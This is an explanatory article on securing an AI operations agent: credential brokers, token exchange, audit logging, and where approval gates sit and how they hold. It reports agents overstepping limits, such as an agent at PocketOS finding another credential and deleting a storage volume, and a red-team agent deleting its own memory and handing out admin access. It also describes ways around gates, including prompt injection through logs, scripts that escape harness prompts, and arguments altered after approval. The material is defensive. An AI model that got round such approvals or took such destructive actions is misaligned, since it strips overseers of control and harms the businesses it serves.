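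The broker has to prove its identity in step 3 because otherwise anyone with a stolen session token could exchange it for other tokens. The standard allows servers to skip this check but warns of that risk.

Exchanging a token doesn't cancel the original, and revoking the session token doesn't automatically cancel the service tokens that the broker has already obtained with it. If the shop ends Maya's session during an attack, the agent could keep reading logs until the last service token expires. That could take up to a minute with 60-second tokens, or up to an hour with one-hour tokens. The shop can cut off access sooner by blocking further calls at the gateway.

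The broker should also request a separate token for each service. Under the standard, a token that covers several services carries every requested permission at every one of them. If the agent needs to read the log store and write to the ticket system, a single token for both would also let it read the ticket system and write to the log store, where it might alter evidence. Separate tokens would carry only the two permissions it needs.

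The current rules of the Model Context Protocol require much of this for tool servers that support authorization. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the July 2026 revision strengthened authorization. That revision requires the client (here, the harness) to name the server it wants a token for. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the server must reject any token not issued for it. It must also not forward the client's token to the service behind it, but use a separate token there, as the shop's gateway does.

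Authorization is optional in MCP, so a buyer can't assume that a tool server checks tokens just because the vendor says it supports the protocol. The buyer can find out by sending the server a token issued for a different service.

When a token lacks a permission, the server names what is missing, and the client can ask for a new token. Model Context Protocol recommends that the client request its earlier permissions together with the missing ones, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. If an agent runs for a long time, its token can accumulate rights from tasks it has already finished. The shop could limit this by starting again with the smallest set of permissions for each alert.

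### Whose identity the agent carries

The token in the example named both Maya and the agent. Some companies let the agent use the employee's own login instead, which takes less work, but Thakker rules this out. The agent can then reach everything the employee can, and other systems can't tell the two apart.

He would give every agent its own identity and then consider who it works for. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business as a whole, so it needs only its own identity and permissions suited to the job. An agent that changes infrastructure usually works for a particular engineer, so each request should also carry the engineer's identity. The agent may then do only what both it and the engineer are allowed to do.

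| Action | Agent's own rights | Maya's rights | Agent acting for Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search checkout logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search payment logs | Yes | No | No |
| Release code to customers | No | Yes | No |
| Write tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Because the agent can use only the rights that it and Maya share, she can't use it to read payment logs that she has no right to see, and an attacker who plants text in a log can't use her rights to release code. The authorization server or the log store has to compare the two sets of rights, because naming both Maya and the agent in a token doesn't enforce this limit. Engineers should test that both kinds of request are refused.

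Most of the shop's runs start with an alert, so there is no employee whose rights could limit the agent's. For those runs, the agent's own rights have to be narrow enough. Thakker suggests separate permissions for proposing and applying changes. The shop's agent could propose changes to code and data, and the usual review and release process would apply them.

Anthropic is less certain whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and thinks the solution may be a blend. In Cowork's desktop design, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a single-session token with reduced rights. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's access, which makes it easier to stop an agent quickly.

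Companies also need a central place to decide which employees may use which tools. An MCP extension lets them do this in the identity provider, the system where employees already log in. As Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* explains, the provider signs a short-lived statement that a particular user may reach a particular server through a particular client. The client exchanges the statement for an access token without showing a consent screen. Carleton announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it.

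This saves employees from repeated consent prompts, but they no longer see each new grant of access, so the security team has to catch any grant that is too broad. The statement also identifies the client application, which may run many agents, so the company may still need a separate identity for each agent.

### What the audit log records

The token standard distinguishes between impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the service sees only the user's identity. With delegation, the token names the user as its subject and the agent as the current actor. The difference shows in the log store's own audit log when the agent searches for checkout errors:

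| Identity in the token | Entry in the log | What an investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's only | Maya searched the checkout logs | Whether she or an agent did it |
| The agent's only | The operations agent searched the checkout logs | Who asked for the search, if anyone |
| Both | The operations agent searched the checkout logs for Maya | Which alert and tool call led to it |
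| A credential shared by all agents | The broker searched the checkout logs | Which agent did it, and for whom |

The shop can close the remaining gap by numbering each tool call and recording the number in the session log, at the gateway and, where possible, in the service. An investigator could then trace a database query back to the alert that led to it. If a service can't record the number, the investigator has to use the gateway's log to make the link.

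A token can record several actors when one agent passes work to another. Jones and colleagues treat the earlier actors as informational only, so services must ignore them when deciding on access. The log store should therefore not grant extra rights because a trusted agent appears earlier in the chain.

Services from different vendors may not record these identities in the same way. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications lack a consistent way to show that an agent is acting for a user. The proposal separates three identities: the registered client application, the person who authorised the work and the actor that carries it out. In the shop's example, these would be the broker, Maya and the agent.

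The problem grows when several services exchange tokens in turn. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the whole chain. Both documents are drafts, so the shop can't assume that its suppliers follow either. It can make one harmless call through each service and check which names appear in that service's log.

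### How a broker can fail

A broker doesn't solve the credential problem, because the agent can still use the secret through it. Thakker writes that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority rather than removing it.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them. Suppose text planted in the shop's logs leads the agent to request every log entry for one customer and copy the results into a ticket that outsiders can read. If the broker checks only that a request comes from the agent, it attaches valid credentials to both calls. A rule limiting log searches to the service named in the alert would block some of these requests, as would a rule against copying log entries into public tickets, but the broker can't derive either rule from the credential.

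The same weakness can appear when users connect their accounts. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on a tool server that uses one fixed identity with an outside service for all its clients:

1. Maya connects her account through the tool server and agrees to give it access. The outside service stores a cookie in her browser that records her consent.
2. An attacker registers a client with the same tool server and sends Maya a link that starts a new request.
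3. Maya clicks the link. The outside service recognises the cookie and the tool server's identity, so it skips the consent screen.
4. The tool server sends the resulting code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use Maya's account through the tool server.

The outside service treats Maya as having already agreed, because it can't distinguish the attacker's client from the legitimate one. To prevent this, the tool server must ask for her consent to each new client before contacting the outside service. It must also send codes only to the exact address that the client registered.

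Another mistake is to treat an identifier as proof of identity. A tool server may give each investigation a number that the agent sends back with later calls. Anyone who sees the number in a log or a ticket could try to use it. The server should record which verified user the number belongs to and refuse it from anyone else.

If the broker uses one database password for every agent, the database can't give the agents different rights, and its log can't show which one made a request. After an incident, staff may have to cut off every agent because they can't revoke access for just one. Forwarding the caller's token to the next service is a poor substitute. Model Context Protocol forbids tool servers from doing this, partly because the next service's log may attribute the request to the wrong source. An attacker could also steal the token from any service that receives it.

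Credentials usually limit which actions an agent can take, but not how often. Thakker told Help Net Security that agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in roughly 36 hours. He didn't name the company or explain how the spending began. A broker might approve every request in such a run, so it should also limit the number of requests and the total cost.

The broker is a valuable target because an attacker who takes it over could use the rights of every agent it serves, across all seven of the shop's systems. The shop should run it on a separate machine from the sandboxes, because code that escaped a sandbox on the same machine could reach the vault. The shop should also keep out of the broker any credential that no agent needs, such as a password that can delete the production database. If a credential is both necessary and dangerous, the broker can require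 approval before releasing it.

Revoking an agent's credentials may not end an attack. If the agent had saved harmful instructions, its next session would load them with fresh credentials. Thakker therefore advises cleaning everything the agent could write to.

### What a broker costs to run

Much of the cost is the engineering work of handling token exchange, expiry, revocation, storage and the different errors that services return. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over MCP from Anthropic, warns that building all this into every agent quickly becomes expensive and fragile. That favours one shared gateway, although the foundation gives no cost figures.

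The delay is probably small. At an assumed 20 milliseconds per exchange, the 60 calls for one alert would take an extra 1.2 seconds. The authorization server would handle 12,000 exchanges a day.

Reusing tokens until they expire would reduce that load. Suppose an investigation lasts five minutes and uses four services throughout. With 60-second tokens, the broker would need about 20 exchanges per alert, or 4,000 a day, instead of 60 per alert. But it would have to store each token by user, agent, service and permissions. If it stored tokens by service alone, it might give one engineer another's access.

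Services that accept only fixed keys create regular maintenance work. If four of the shop's seven systems needed such keys, and each key took an hour to replace every three months, the work would take 16 hours a year. Each replacement can also interrupt the agent if the broker and the service don't change keys at the same time.

The shop also has to decide what happens when the broker stops working. If the broker fails closed, a 30-minute outage would hold up 12 or 13 alerts. Keeping an emergency key in the sandbox would avoid the delay but bring back the risk the broker was meant to remove. Giving engineers their own emergency access so they can investigate by hand is safer. The broker should also not depend on the shop's production database or deployment pipeline, because the agent is most useful when one of those has failed.

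## Where an approval gate can sit

A broker that requires approval before it releases a dangerous credential is one kind of approval gate. A company can also put a gate on the agent's plan, in the harness, at the tool gateway, in the change pipeline (the steps for reviewing, testing and releasing a change) or in the system the action affects. The gate's position determines what the approver can see and how easily an action can bypass the gate.

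The shop's agent proposes four database changes each day. In one case, checkout has slowed down, and the agent traces the problem to a table of saved shopping carts that has grown to 5 million rows. It proposes deleting the 4 million carts that nobody has used for 90 days. If its statement leaves out the date condition, the database will delete all 5 million, including the carts of customers who are about to pay.

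| Position | What the approver sees | Routes that avoid the gate | What a refusal does | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A description of the work, before any statement exists | Any later action that departs from the plan | The harness keeps the agent to read-only tools | The engineer who assigned the work |
| Harness | The tool call and the conversation before it | Scripts that are already running, programs outside the harness | The harness doesn't pass on the call | The team that maintains the agent, or each user |
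| Tool gateway | The tool, its arguments and the caller's identity | Direct connections to the database | The gateway returns an error | The platform or security team |
| Issue of a credential | Who wants which rights, and for how long | Credentials that the agent already has or can find | The database rejects the connection | The identity or security team |
| Change pipeline | The text of the change and its test results | Direct connections, administrators' overrides | The release job fails | The engineers who own the code and its releases |
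| Target system | The exact statement and, if the system can calculate it, the effect | Routes beneath the system, such as deleting its disk | The database doesn't run the statement | The database administrators |

### The plan and the tool call

With a gate on the plan, the agent has read-only access until someone approves a description of the work, such as "remove carts unused for 90 days". An engineer reviewing the plan can catch a mistaken aim, such as removing carts that the marketing team still sends reminders about, but can't catch a missing date condition because the agent hasn't yet written the statement that deletes the carts.

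Once someone has approved the plan, this gate alone can't block any of the agent's actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies, recommends comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before execution. It also recommends cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions, which would reveal any change to an approved plan. But deciding whether a database statement fits a plan written in English takes judgement. The shop would do better to turn the plan into a rule that a later gate can check, such as "this run may change only the carts table".

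The approval gate should also require a plan only when an investigation leads to a change. Requiring one for every alert would mean 200 approvals a day, mostly for work that changes nothing.

A gate in the harness can show the approver more. If the agent calls a database tool, the approval prompt can display the whole statement, and a careful reader will see that the date condition is missing. But if the agent has put the statement in a script, the prompt may show only the command that starts the script, and a single approval covers everything the script does. If the approver refuses, the harness reports to the model that the call failed, and the model may try something else.

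### Rules at the tool gateway

A tool gateway checks calls from every agent that uses it, so one team can maintain the rules for all of them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells such a gateway. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026), the gateway intercepts each request and checks it against the customer's policies before allowing or denying access to a tool. A request succeeds only if a policy permits it and no active policy forbids it.

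The shop could therefore permit a tool that proposes database changes but not one that applies them. The gateway omits from its tool list any action that the current policies would always deny, so the second tool wouldn't appear there. This avoids failed calls but doesn't block access to the database, since a model that can write scripts could write one that connects without the tool.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that policies can depend on the user's identity and on the tool's arguments. The identity is more trustworthy because, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out, it comes from a token that the model can't manipulate, while the model writes the arguments itself. Suppose the shop permits deletions of up to 10,000 rows without approval. If the model gives the row count in one argument and the delete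 statement in another, the count may not match the number of rows the statement would delete, so the database tool should count the rows itself.

Policies can also contain mistakes. AWS uses mathematical analysis to find contradictions in them and to check whether a revised policy permits more than the old one. In one AWS example, an engineer adds a condition to an exception. The revised policy looks stricter, but it permits an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked.

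The gateway has only two answers, allow and deny, so a company that wants a person to decide has to add that step. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes three ways to do so:

- A policy forbids the agent to complete certain cases, and a person handles those.
- A workflow pauses at a fixed checkpoint until a person answers.
- The company writes its own code to inspect each action and pass some of them to a supervisor.

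When a policy forbids an action, the refusal doesn't notify anyone, so something else has to request a review and carry out the action after approval. For the carts, the refused call could create a pending change that the pipeline applies once a database administrator approves it.

In one AWS example, an agent may renew food benefits without review if the household's income hasn't changed and a model confidence score is at least 0.92. If the agent supplies that score, it partly decides whether a person reviews its work. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends the safer approach of using fixed rules to decide which actions need approval, because hostile text could lead a model to classify a dangerous request as low-risk.

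The same guidance says reviewers need to see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. Text planted in the shop's logs could shape that reasoning too, so the approval screen should get the most important fact, the number of carts the statement would delete, directly from the database.

In AWS's workflow service, the paused workflow issues a token, and an approval application returns it with a yes or a no. The application holds the credentials needed to return the token, so reviewers don't need them. The agent must not have these credentials, because with them and the token it could approve its own request.

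A gateway can also appear to enforce rules when it doesn't. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting that records what a policy would have done but blocks nothing. The setting can apply to one policy or to the whole policy engine, and in the second case even policies marked as active block nothing.

AWS's developer guide lists enforcement as the engine's default, but the documentation for an AWS set-up library lists logging only. Two teams that leave the setting unchanged could therefore get opposite results. Teams should send a forbidden but harmless call through each gateway and check that it is blocked.

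The shop can test a new rule in logging mode, where AWS counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. With 12,000 calls a day, the shop could see within a few days whether the rule would interrupt ordinary work.

### Approval before the credential

The shop's broker can withhold the right to delete carts until a database administrator approves. If the administrator refuses, the agent has no credential that the database will accept. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners supports placing the gate at the broker. It calls for just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions and for each agent to prove its identity again before every privileged call.

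Approving "delete rights on the carts table for five minutes" lets the agent run any delete on that table during that time, including the version without the date condition. The shop can fix this by narrowing the credential to one operation. For example, the database could store a procedure that deletes only carts unused for 90 days, and the temporary account could have permission to run only that procedure. This takes preparation for each kind of change, so it suits changes that recur.

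The gate also fails if the agent can find another credential that works, as the one at PocketOS did.

### Review and release in the change pipeline

In a pipeline, the agent puts its statement in a file and opens a pull request, which proposes adding the file to the main version of the code. An engineer reads the statement and the test results before deciding whether to approve the change. Once the file is added, a separate job applies the change to the production database, and the company can require another approval before that job starts.

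GitHub calls the target of a deployment job an environment. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a company can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one of them needs to approve the job. The job can't read the environment's secrets until then. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* adds that the workflow fails if a reviewer rejects the job. If the company stores its database password as one of those secrets, the approval controls access to the password as well as whether the job runs.

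Storing the password in the production environment protects it even when the agent changes the pipeline itself. If the agent's pull request also removes the environment's name from the file that defines the release job, the job will no longer wait for approval, but it won't receive the password. A password available to the whole repository lacks this protection, so the shop shouldn't keep a second copy there.

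Several settings can weaken the gate:

- Administrators can bypass it by default. The company has to turn this off for each environment.
- The person who started a release can approve it if they are on the list of reviewers, unless the company blocks self-review.
- Jobs on a company's own build machines don't run in an isolated container, even if they use an environment. Code from another job on the same machine might therefore find the password.
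- On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories.

An approval can come from a program without any person looking at the change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that an approval from its AI reviewer could count towards a repository's required approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Outside services can also approve deployments automatically. The shop should exclude the folder with its database changes from Copilot's approvals and record whether a person or a program approved each change.

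Reviewers in the pipeline see the exact text of a change but may not know what it will do in production. If the test database contains only old carts, the tests will pass with or without the date condition. The pipeline could run a read-only count against production first and show the result to the reviewer.

### A gate in the target system

A gate in the database applies to every statement the database receives, whichever tool or script sent it. The agent's account could have permission to add a statement to a table of pending changes but not to run it. An administrator would see the statement and the number of rows it would delete, and run it from a different account. An administrator who expected 4 million rows and saw 5 million would likely notice the error.

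The administrator may not know why the agent proposed the change, so the request should include the alert and the ticket. The shop would probably also have to build the approval step itself, since databases usually check an account's permissions without waiting for a second person. For a vendor's service, the approval step depends on what the vendor offers. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, makes a deletion reversible but doesn't require approval in advance.

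An approval gate in the database can't block actions taken directly on the underlying storage. The agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume through the hosting company, so it would not have triggered a confirmation step inside the database.

### When a refusal holds

Each position leaves some routes open, and this matters most if the agent can reach them. The argument for tying gates to credentials is as follows:

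1. A gate binds only if every route to the effect passes through it.
2. An agent that holds a working credential has another route.
3. So the gate must control the credential or sit in the target system.

An approval gate is binding if a refused action can't take effect. It is harder to decide what counts as the effect. For example, an online shop may want to stop an agent from destroying its customers' carts. A gate that checks only for delete statements would still let the agent destroy them by removing the whole table, releasing faulty code or restoring an old backup over current data.

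Even a gate that checks every call can miss the calls' combined effect. Uchibeke notes that a series of individually permitted transfers can add up to one that the rules forbid. With a limit of 10,000 rows per call, the shop's agent could delete 4 million carts in 400 calls without approval. The gate therefore needs to limit the running total as well as each call.

Complete mediation has to cover every use of a right, not just the first. The six-agency guidance describes a system that checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who later takes over one component can use rights that the system should have checked again for each request.

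An approval gate that an agent can bypass may still be worth having. An agent that makes an honest mistake will often use the tool it was given, so requiring approval for that tool can stop the mistake. But a company can't rely on such a gate for irreversible actions, because a blocked agent may look for another way to finish the task.

The second premise holds only if the credential grants the relevant permission and the agent can connect to a system that accepts it. A read-only password doesn't let anyone delete carts, and even a password with full rights is useless in a sandbox that can't connect to the database, unless the agent can send it somewhere else or get another program to use it.

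Withholding the database password from an agent gives little protection if the agent can change a program that holds the password. The shop's website, for example, already has permission to change carts, so an agent that can release code to the website can make it delete them.

An approval gate has to control something that the action can't happen without, such as a credential, a network route or the target system's own authorization check. For example, if the database accepts connections only from the release pipeline, the agent can't use a stolen password from its sandbox. Credentials are often the most practical choice, because most systems already check them.

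The shop can use this to test its gates by working backwards from the deletion of carts. Its engineers can list every account that could delete carts, then find out where each password is stored and which programs use it. Suppose they find four accounts, belonging to the website, the release pipeline, the administrators and the backup system. For each account, they should check whether the agent can obtain the password, change a program that uses it or give that program instructions. If the agent can do any of these without approval, it can get around the gate. The engineers should then refuse a test change and try to make it anyway, using only what the agent has access to.

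### Why prompts in the harness are a hard case

Approval prompts in the harness are easy to introduce and can stop a mistake before it reaches any company system. But the harness checks the model's requests, so it can miss actions taken by a program that an earlier request started. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA's explanation that an application loses visibility once control passes to such a program.

Suppose an engineer approves a diagnostic script for the checkout problem. If the script contains the delete statement and can reach the database with a working password, it can delete the carts without further approval. If a sandbox blocked that connection, the agent would have to use a tool the harness controls, and the harness could require approval before the deletion.

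The sandbox also makes many prompts unnecessary. Anthropic reports that adding one to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work within the sandbox's limits largely without interruption. This figure doesn't measure safety, but fewer prompts let people focus on requests to go beyond those limits, where the sandbox can enforce a refusal.

An approval prompt also has to appear before the code it is meant to control starts running, and in the Claude Code flaws described earlier, it appeared too late.

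The shop can reasonably use approval prompts for actions that the sandbox already confines or that engineers can easily reverse. For the deletion of 4 million carts, the harness can prompt for approval first, but the database or the pipeline should still block the deletion until someone approves it there. Even a gate that can't be bypassed depends on the approver's judgement to catch a bad request.

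### Fixed rules before each tool call

A program can also apply fixed rules in the harness, with no person or model involved. In March 2026, Uchibeke proposed a standard for this called the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists the actions it may take and their limits, such as the largest payment it may make.

Before each tool call, the harness runs a check and waits for the result:

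1. The check confirms that the passport is active and lists the requested kind of action.
2. It finds the policy for that action. If there is none, it refuses.
3. It checks that the agent's identity has had enough verification for the policy.
4. It compares the arguments with the limits and refuses if any rule fails.
5. It returns its decision and signs a log entry.

The design also includes a third answer, which would send a request to a person, but the published software doesn't implement it. Companies that want human approval have to build that part themselves.

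In 1,000 requests to the hosted version, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting network time. The local version took 174 milliseconds, mainly because it started a separate Python program for each check. Checking all 60 calls for one of the shop's alerts would add about 3 seconds plus network time with the hosted version, or about 10 seconds with the local one.

Uchibeke tested the idea in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which participants tried to get an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy permitted almost everything, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded. In several sessions the participant got the model to request the transfer, but the policy check blocked it.

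This is good evidence that a fixed rule still holds when someone persuades the model. The 0% figure is weaker evidence of how well a realistic policy would work. In one place, Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as having zero capabilities and a $0 limit, which would block every transfer, legitimate or not. Another passage describes the policy as permitting transfers to listed recipients within set limits. The results don't include ordinary customers' transfers, so they can't show how often the check would refuse legitimate work.

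Participants also chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed. Most relied on persuasion instead of technical attacks. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the software and ran the contest. Above all, the contest didn't test whether an agent could go around the check. The paper assumes that the harness runs the check before every call and that nobody has tampered with it. A script that can contact the bank directly with a valid key bypasses the rules.

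### Separate rights to propose and apply

A company can close many of these routes by letting the agent propose changes but not apply them. If one credential allows both, review happens only if the agent requests it, and the agent cannot be relied on to do that after a prompt injection or when it persists in trying to finish a task.

The shop's agent could write to its own branch and open pull requests, while only the release pipeline could apply database changes. The agent could still prepare all 44 of its daily proposals without waiting for approval between them. A rejected proposal leaves production unchanged, and the pull request records the proposed change. The separation fails if the agent can edit the review rules, merge its own change or give instructions to the account that applies it.

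The person who asks for a change shouldn't be the only one to approve it. When someone asks Copilot to create a pull request, GitHub doesn't count that person's approval towards the required number. Otherwise an engineer could ask the agent for code, approve it and release it without involving a colleague, even though the rules seem to require two people.

The six-agency guidance suggests a similar split into separate orchestrator, reader and actuator agents. In the shop, the reader could search the logs, the orchestrator could assemble the proposal and the actuator could apply it after approval. All three could use the same model, as long as each has its own credentials and the reader's are read-only. The actuator should accept only an approved change, not free text from the other agents, because an attacker could plant text in the logs that passes from one agent to the next.

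An agent that can only propose changes can still do harm, because build machines may run its code before anyone reads it. Those machines should hold no production passwords. During an outage, the shop may need a change faster than the normal process allows. An engineer can then apply it under their own name, without giving the agent permanent permission to apply changes itself.

### What the six agencies ask for

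CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security bodies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. On human approval, it makes these main requests:

- The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.
- An agent shouldn't carry out a high-impact action until a person has approved it.
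- Approval or review should come before actions where a mistake is costly. The guidance gives system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples.
- The system should hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it.
- The organisation should classify actions by their likely impact and reversibility, and say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

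The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and they want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they use the same model and read the same planted text, so the shop shouldn't treat it as a replacement for the administrator who reviews cart deletions.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why the gate has to check the whole request. An insider asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has broad write access to the file system. An approver who saw only "install security patch" would have agreed. Holding the deletion for approval would have stopped the agent from destroying the evidence, unless it could delete the files some other way.

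The guidance doesn't rank the possible positions for a gate or report measurements of how well approvals work. But its other recommendations favour gates that an agent can't easily avoid, including a central policy check for every request and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Deleting 4 million carts from a production database doesn't fit that description, even with an approval gate. Having the agent draft the statement for an administrator to run comes closer, though an agent that reads production logs may still handle sensitive customer data.

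## What an approval covers and what happens while the agent waits

The shop's database administrator approves the cart deletion after reading a statement and a row count, but the deletion may not run for hours. If the statement or the table changes in the meantime, the deletion will differ from what the administrator approved.

European payment rules deal with a similar problem by linking a remote payment's approval code to the amount and payee, so a change to either makes the code invalid (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, *Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026).

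### What to tie an approval to

A company should tie each approval to the exact action with all its arguments, the state of the target when the approver reviewed it, and the approver's identity. Each approval should also have an expiry time and be valid for only one use.

The gate has to store the call before it asks for approval, so that the approved action can't change afterward. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that puts each call into a standard form and calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes. The approver's phone signs the digest, and the gateway runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent sends different arguments after the approval, the gateway refuses them.

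The team scripted four kinds of attack that occur after a person has approved an action: swapping the arguments, reusing an old approval, stretching a standing approval to a new recipient, and changing where a file link points. All four succeeded every time against approvals tied only to a run or session, and none succeeded against the gateway. The approvers were simulated, so the experiment tested the mechanism, not people's attention. The gateway took about 7 milliseconds to process a call and verify its approval, excluding network time.

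Common agent frameworks often lack this protection. Of the eight approval features the team could test, three ran only the approved call. Four let another party change the call after approval, and one blocked changes made through its normal interface but not changes made by someone who could write to its stored sessions. LangGraph and Agno, for example, ran whatever arguments the saved conversation contained when it resumed. The shop can test its own harness by pausing a harmless call, editing an argument in the saved state, approving the call and checking which version runs.

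Even when an agent runs exactly the command that was approved, the command can do more than its text shows. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026, working draft) gives the example of an approved command that saves changes to a code repository. A hook in the repository adds other edited files first, so the command saves more than the approver expected. Databases can have similar hooks, called triggers, which might delete customers' reminder emails along with their carts. The account that runs the deletion should have no rights beyond the carts table, and the administrator should check what the table's triggers do.

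The approver's identity must come from a login that the agent can't use or imitate. Kodathala and colleagues describe a red-team case in which an outsider changed a Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave away administrative access.

### A change approved at 14:02 that runs at 16:40

Suppose that at 14:02 the administrator approves deleting carts unused for 90 days. The count shows that this would delete 4 million of the table's 5 million rows. The release pipeline is busy, so the statement has to wait.

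At 15:10 an engineer fixing another fault rebuilds the table. The new version has an extra column, and its "last used" column mistakenly holds the date the customer created each cart. About 700,000 carts that customers still use now look abandoned. At 16:40 the pipeline runs the approved statement, which deletes 4.7 million carts.

| Tie | Would it have stopped the deletion? | What it catches in other cases |
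|---|---|---|
| Exact action and arguments | No, the statement is the same | A statement that loses its date condition after approval |
| State of the table | Yes | Other changes to what the approver relied on |
| Approver | No, the administrator did approve it | Approval by the agent or by someone without authority |
| Expiry time | Yes, if it is shorter than 2 hours 38 minutes | Forgotten approvals |
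| Single use | No, this is the first run | An accidental second run |

A one-hour expiry would have prevented the deletion only because the wait was long. If the engineer had rebuilt the table at 14:10 and the deletion had run at 14:30, the approval would still have been valid. Only the check on the table's state addresses the cause, which is that the table changed after the approval.

Atlas (2024), a tool for managing database structure, makes this check with a plan file. The file contains fingerprints of the database's current and desired states, and the commands to get from one to the other. Atlas runs the commands only if the database still matches the first fingerprint. With a similar plan, the extra column would have changed the database's fingerprint and stopped the deletion.

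The fingerprint covers the structure of the tables, so it would have missed the fault if the engineer had only overwritten the dates. A fingerprint of every row wouldn't work either, because customers change their carts all day. The shop can instead run the deletion in a transaction, a group of database operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. The database undoes the deletion if the number of deleted rows differs from the approved 4 million by more than 1%, and here it would have differed by 17.5%.

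Counting the rows in a separate step beforehand would leave a short gap in which the table could change again. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025), the first study devoted to these flaws in language-model agents, proposes merging the two steps into one tool. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this and two other measures reduced their rate from 12% to 8%. Where the target supports transactions, using one gives stronger protection because the database itself enforces it.

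An approval should also name the target. Atlas' *Do I need to plan/approve for every database* explains that one approved plan can serve every database that starts in the same state, which saves work when a company runs many copies. But the shop's staging database may have the same structure as production, and an administrator who approves deleting test data in staging hasn't agreed to delete customers' carts in production.

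### How Terraform treats a stale plan

Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for creating and changing servers and networks from configuration files, can save a plan for someone to review and apply later. In kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, another user explains how Terraform checks whether the plan is still current. Terraform records the infrastructure it manages in a file called the state. Each saved version of the state has a lineage, which identifies the series it belongs to, and a serial number, which increases with every new version. The plan file includes both, and Terraform won't apply the plan unless both match the latest state.

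HashiCorp's *Run modes and options* says its hosted service automatically discards a saved plan if the state changes before anyone confirms it. The service may also discard plans not confirmed within a few weeks. A few weeks is far too long for the shop, which should set its own expiry.

The check compares versions of Terraform's record, and the record can differ from the real infrastructure. If an engineer changes a server by hand, the serial number stays the same and the old plan still looks current. The shop can run Terraform's refresh-only mode just before applying a plan. If that finds a difference and updates the record, the saved plan becomes stale and someone has to review a new one.

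According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats being passed a saved plan as approval and applies it without asking for confirmation, even if the plan deletes resources. It doesn't check who reviewed the plan, so anyone who can run `terraform apply` with production credentials can approve one. The shop should let only the release pipeline run the command, and the pipeline should check that the plan file is identical to the one the reviewer approved.

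Ordinary runs, which plan and apply in one sequence, avoid some stale plans by making other work wait. HashiCorp's *Run states and stages* explains that each workspace (a set of infrastructure with its own state) processes its runs in order. A run waiting for confirmation therefore holds up the ones behind it. Saved-plan runs skip this queue while planning, so other work can continue, but that work may make their plans stale. They suit teams that have slow approvers and can accept repeating some reviews.

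### Approving every time or once for many runs

If an approval is single-use, the agent must ask again each time it needs the same thing. NVIDIA accepts these repeated prompts for actions that would break a sandbox's isolation, and its guidance states that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." NVIDIA's example is a shell start-up file, whose commands run whenever someone opens a terminal. A user may have a good reason to let the agent edit the file once, but if the tool remembers that approval, a later prompt injection can add hostile commands without new approval. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* gives the university's developers the same rule.

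The same guidance warns that people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. Asking afresh for all 3,600 daily calls that would prompt under the shop's default settings would make this worse. NVIDIA avoids the problem by limiting where the rule applies:

1. Company-wide rules block the most sensitive files, and no user can approve an exception.
2. The agent can read and write in its working folder without asking, except for configuration files.
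3. An allowlist permits specific operations that the agent needs elsewhere.
4. Everything else needs a person's approval each time.

NVIDIA doesn't reject all standing permissions, since the third tier is also one. An allowlist entry can be better than a remembered approval because someone can review it in advance and limit it to one operation. A person who clicks "always allow" in the middle of a task rarely does either.

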